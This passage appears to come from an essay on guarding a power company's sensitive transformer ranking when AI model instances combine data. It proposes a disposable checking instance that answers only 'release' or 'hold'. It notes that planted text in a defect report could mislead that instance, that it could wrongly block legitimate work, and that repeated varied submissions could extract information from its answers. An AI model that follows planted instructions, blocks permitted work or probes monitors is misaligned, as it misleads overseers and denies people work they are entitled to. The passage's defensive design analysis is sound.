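For the power company's own work, the best person to approve the plan is probably a second planner who already has permission to see the ranking. Nobody else then has to see it, and one dishonest planner can't act alone. This doesn't help if the two planners collude, and a busy colleague may approve everything.

An ordinary program could then enforce the approved plan by checking that the instances read only the listed tables and that the result went only to the named recipient. But it couldn't detect a harmful purpose that the planners had missed.

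A separate model instance could read the whole result, answer only "release" or "hold", and then be discarded. Each answer would carry at most one bit, like a yes or no from the temporary copies in Kravchenko and colleagues' system. If the company ran this instance on its own machines and kept no log of its reasoning, the secret would be unlikely to spread. The main danger is that the instance might make mistakes, either because text planted in a defect report misleads it or because it holds back legitimate work, as happens with providers' false blocks. Someone who could submit many slightly different results might also learn something from the pattern of answers. A person should therefore review the doubtful cases, and that person would again need permission to see the ranking.

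A permanent office to combine information from different departments would be excessive for three maintenance tables, but a larger organisation might create one. The United States did this after the commission's report. According to the Center for Public Integrity, a 2004 law created a director of national intelligence to coordinate the agencies and a National Counterterrorism Center to bring their counterterrorism work together. Such an office can build the expertise that the Army lacked at Oak Ridge, but it also becomes the most valuable target for a spy.

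The AI provider has seen more misuse than any single customer and can compare requests across many customers. But it can't easily judge whether a particular planner has a good reason to rank transformers, and it would have to see the ranking to check the assembled result. A company that had split its tables among several providers so that none of them could see the ranking would have to give one of them everything.
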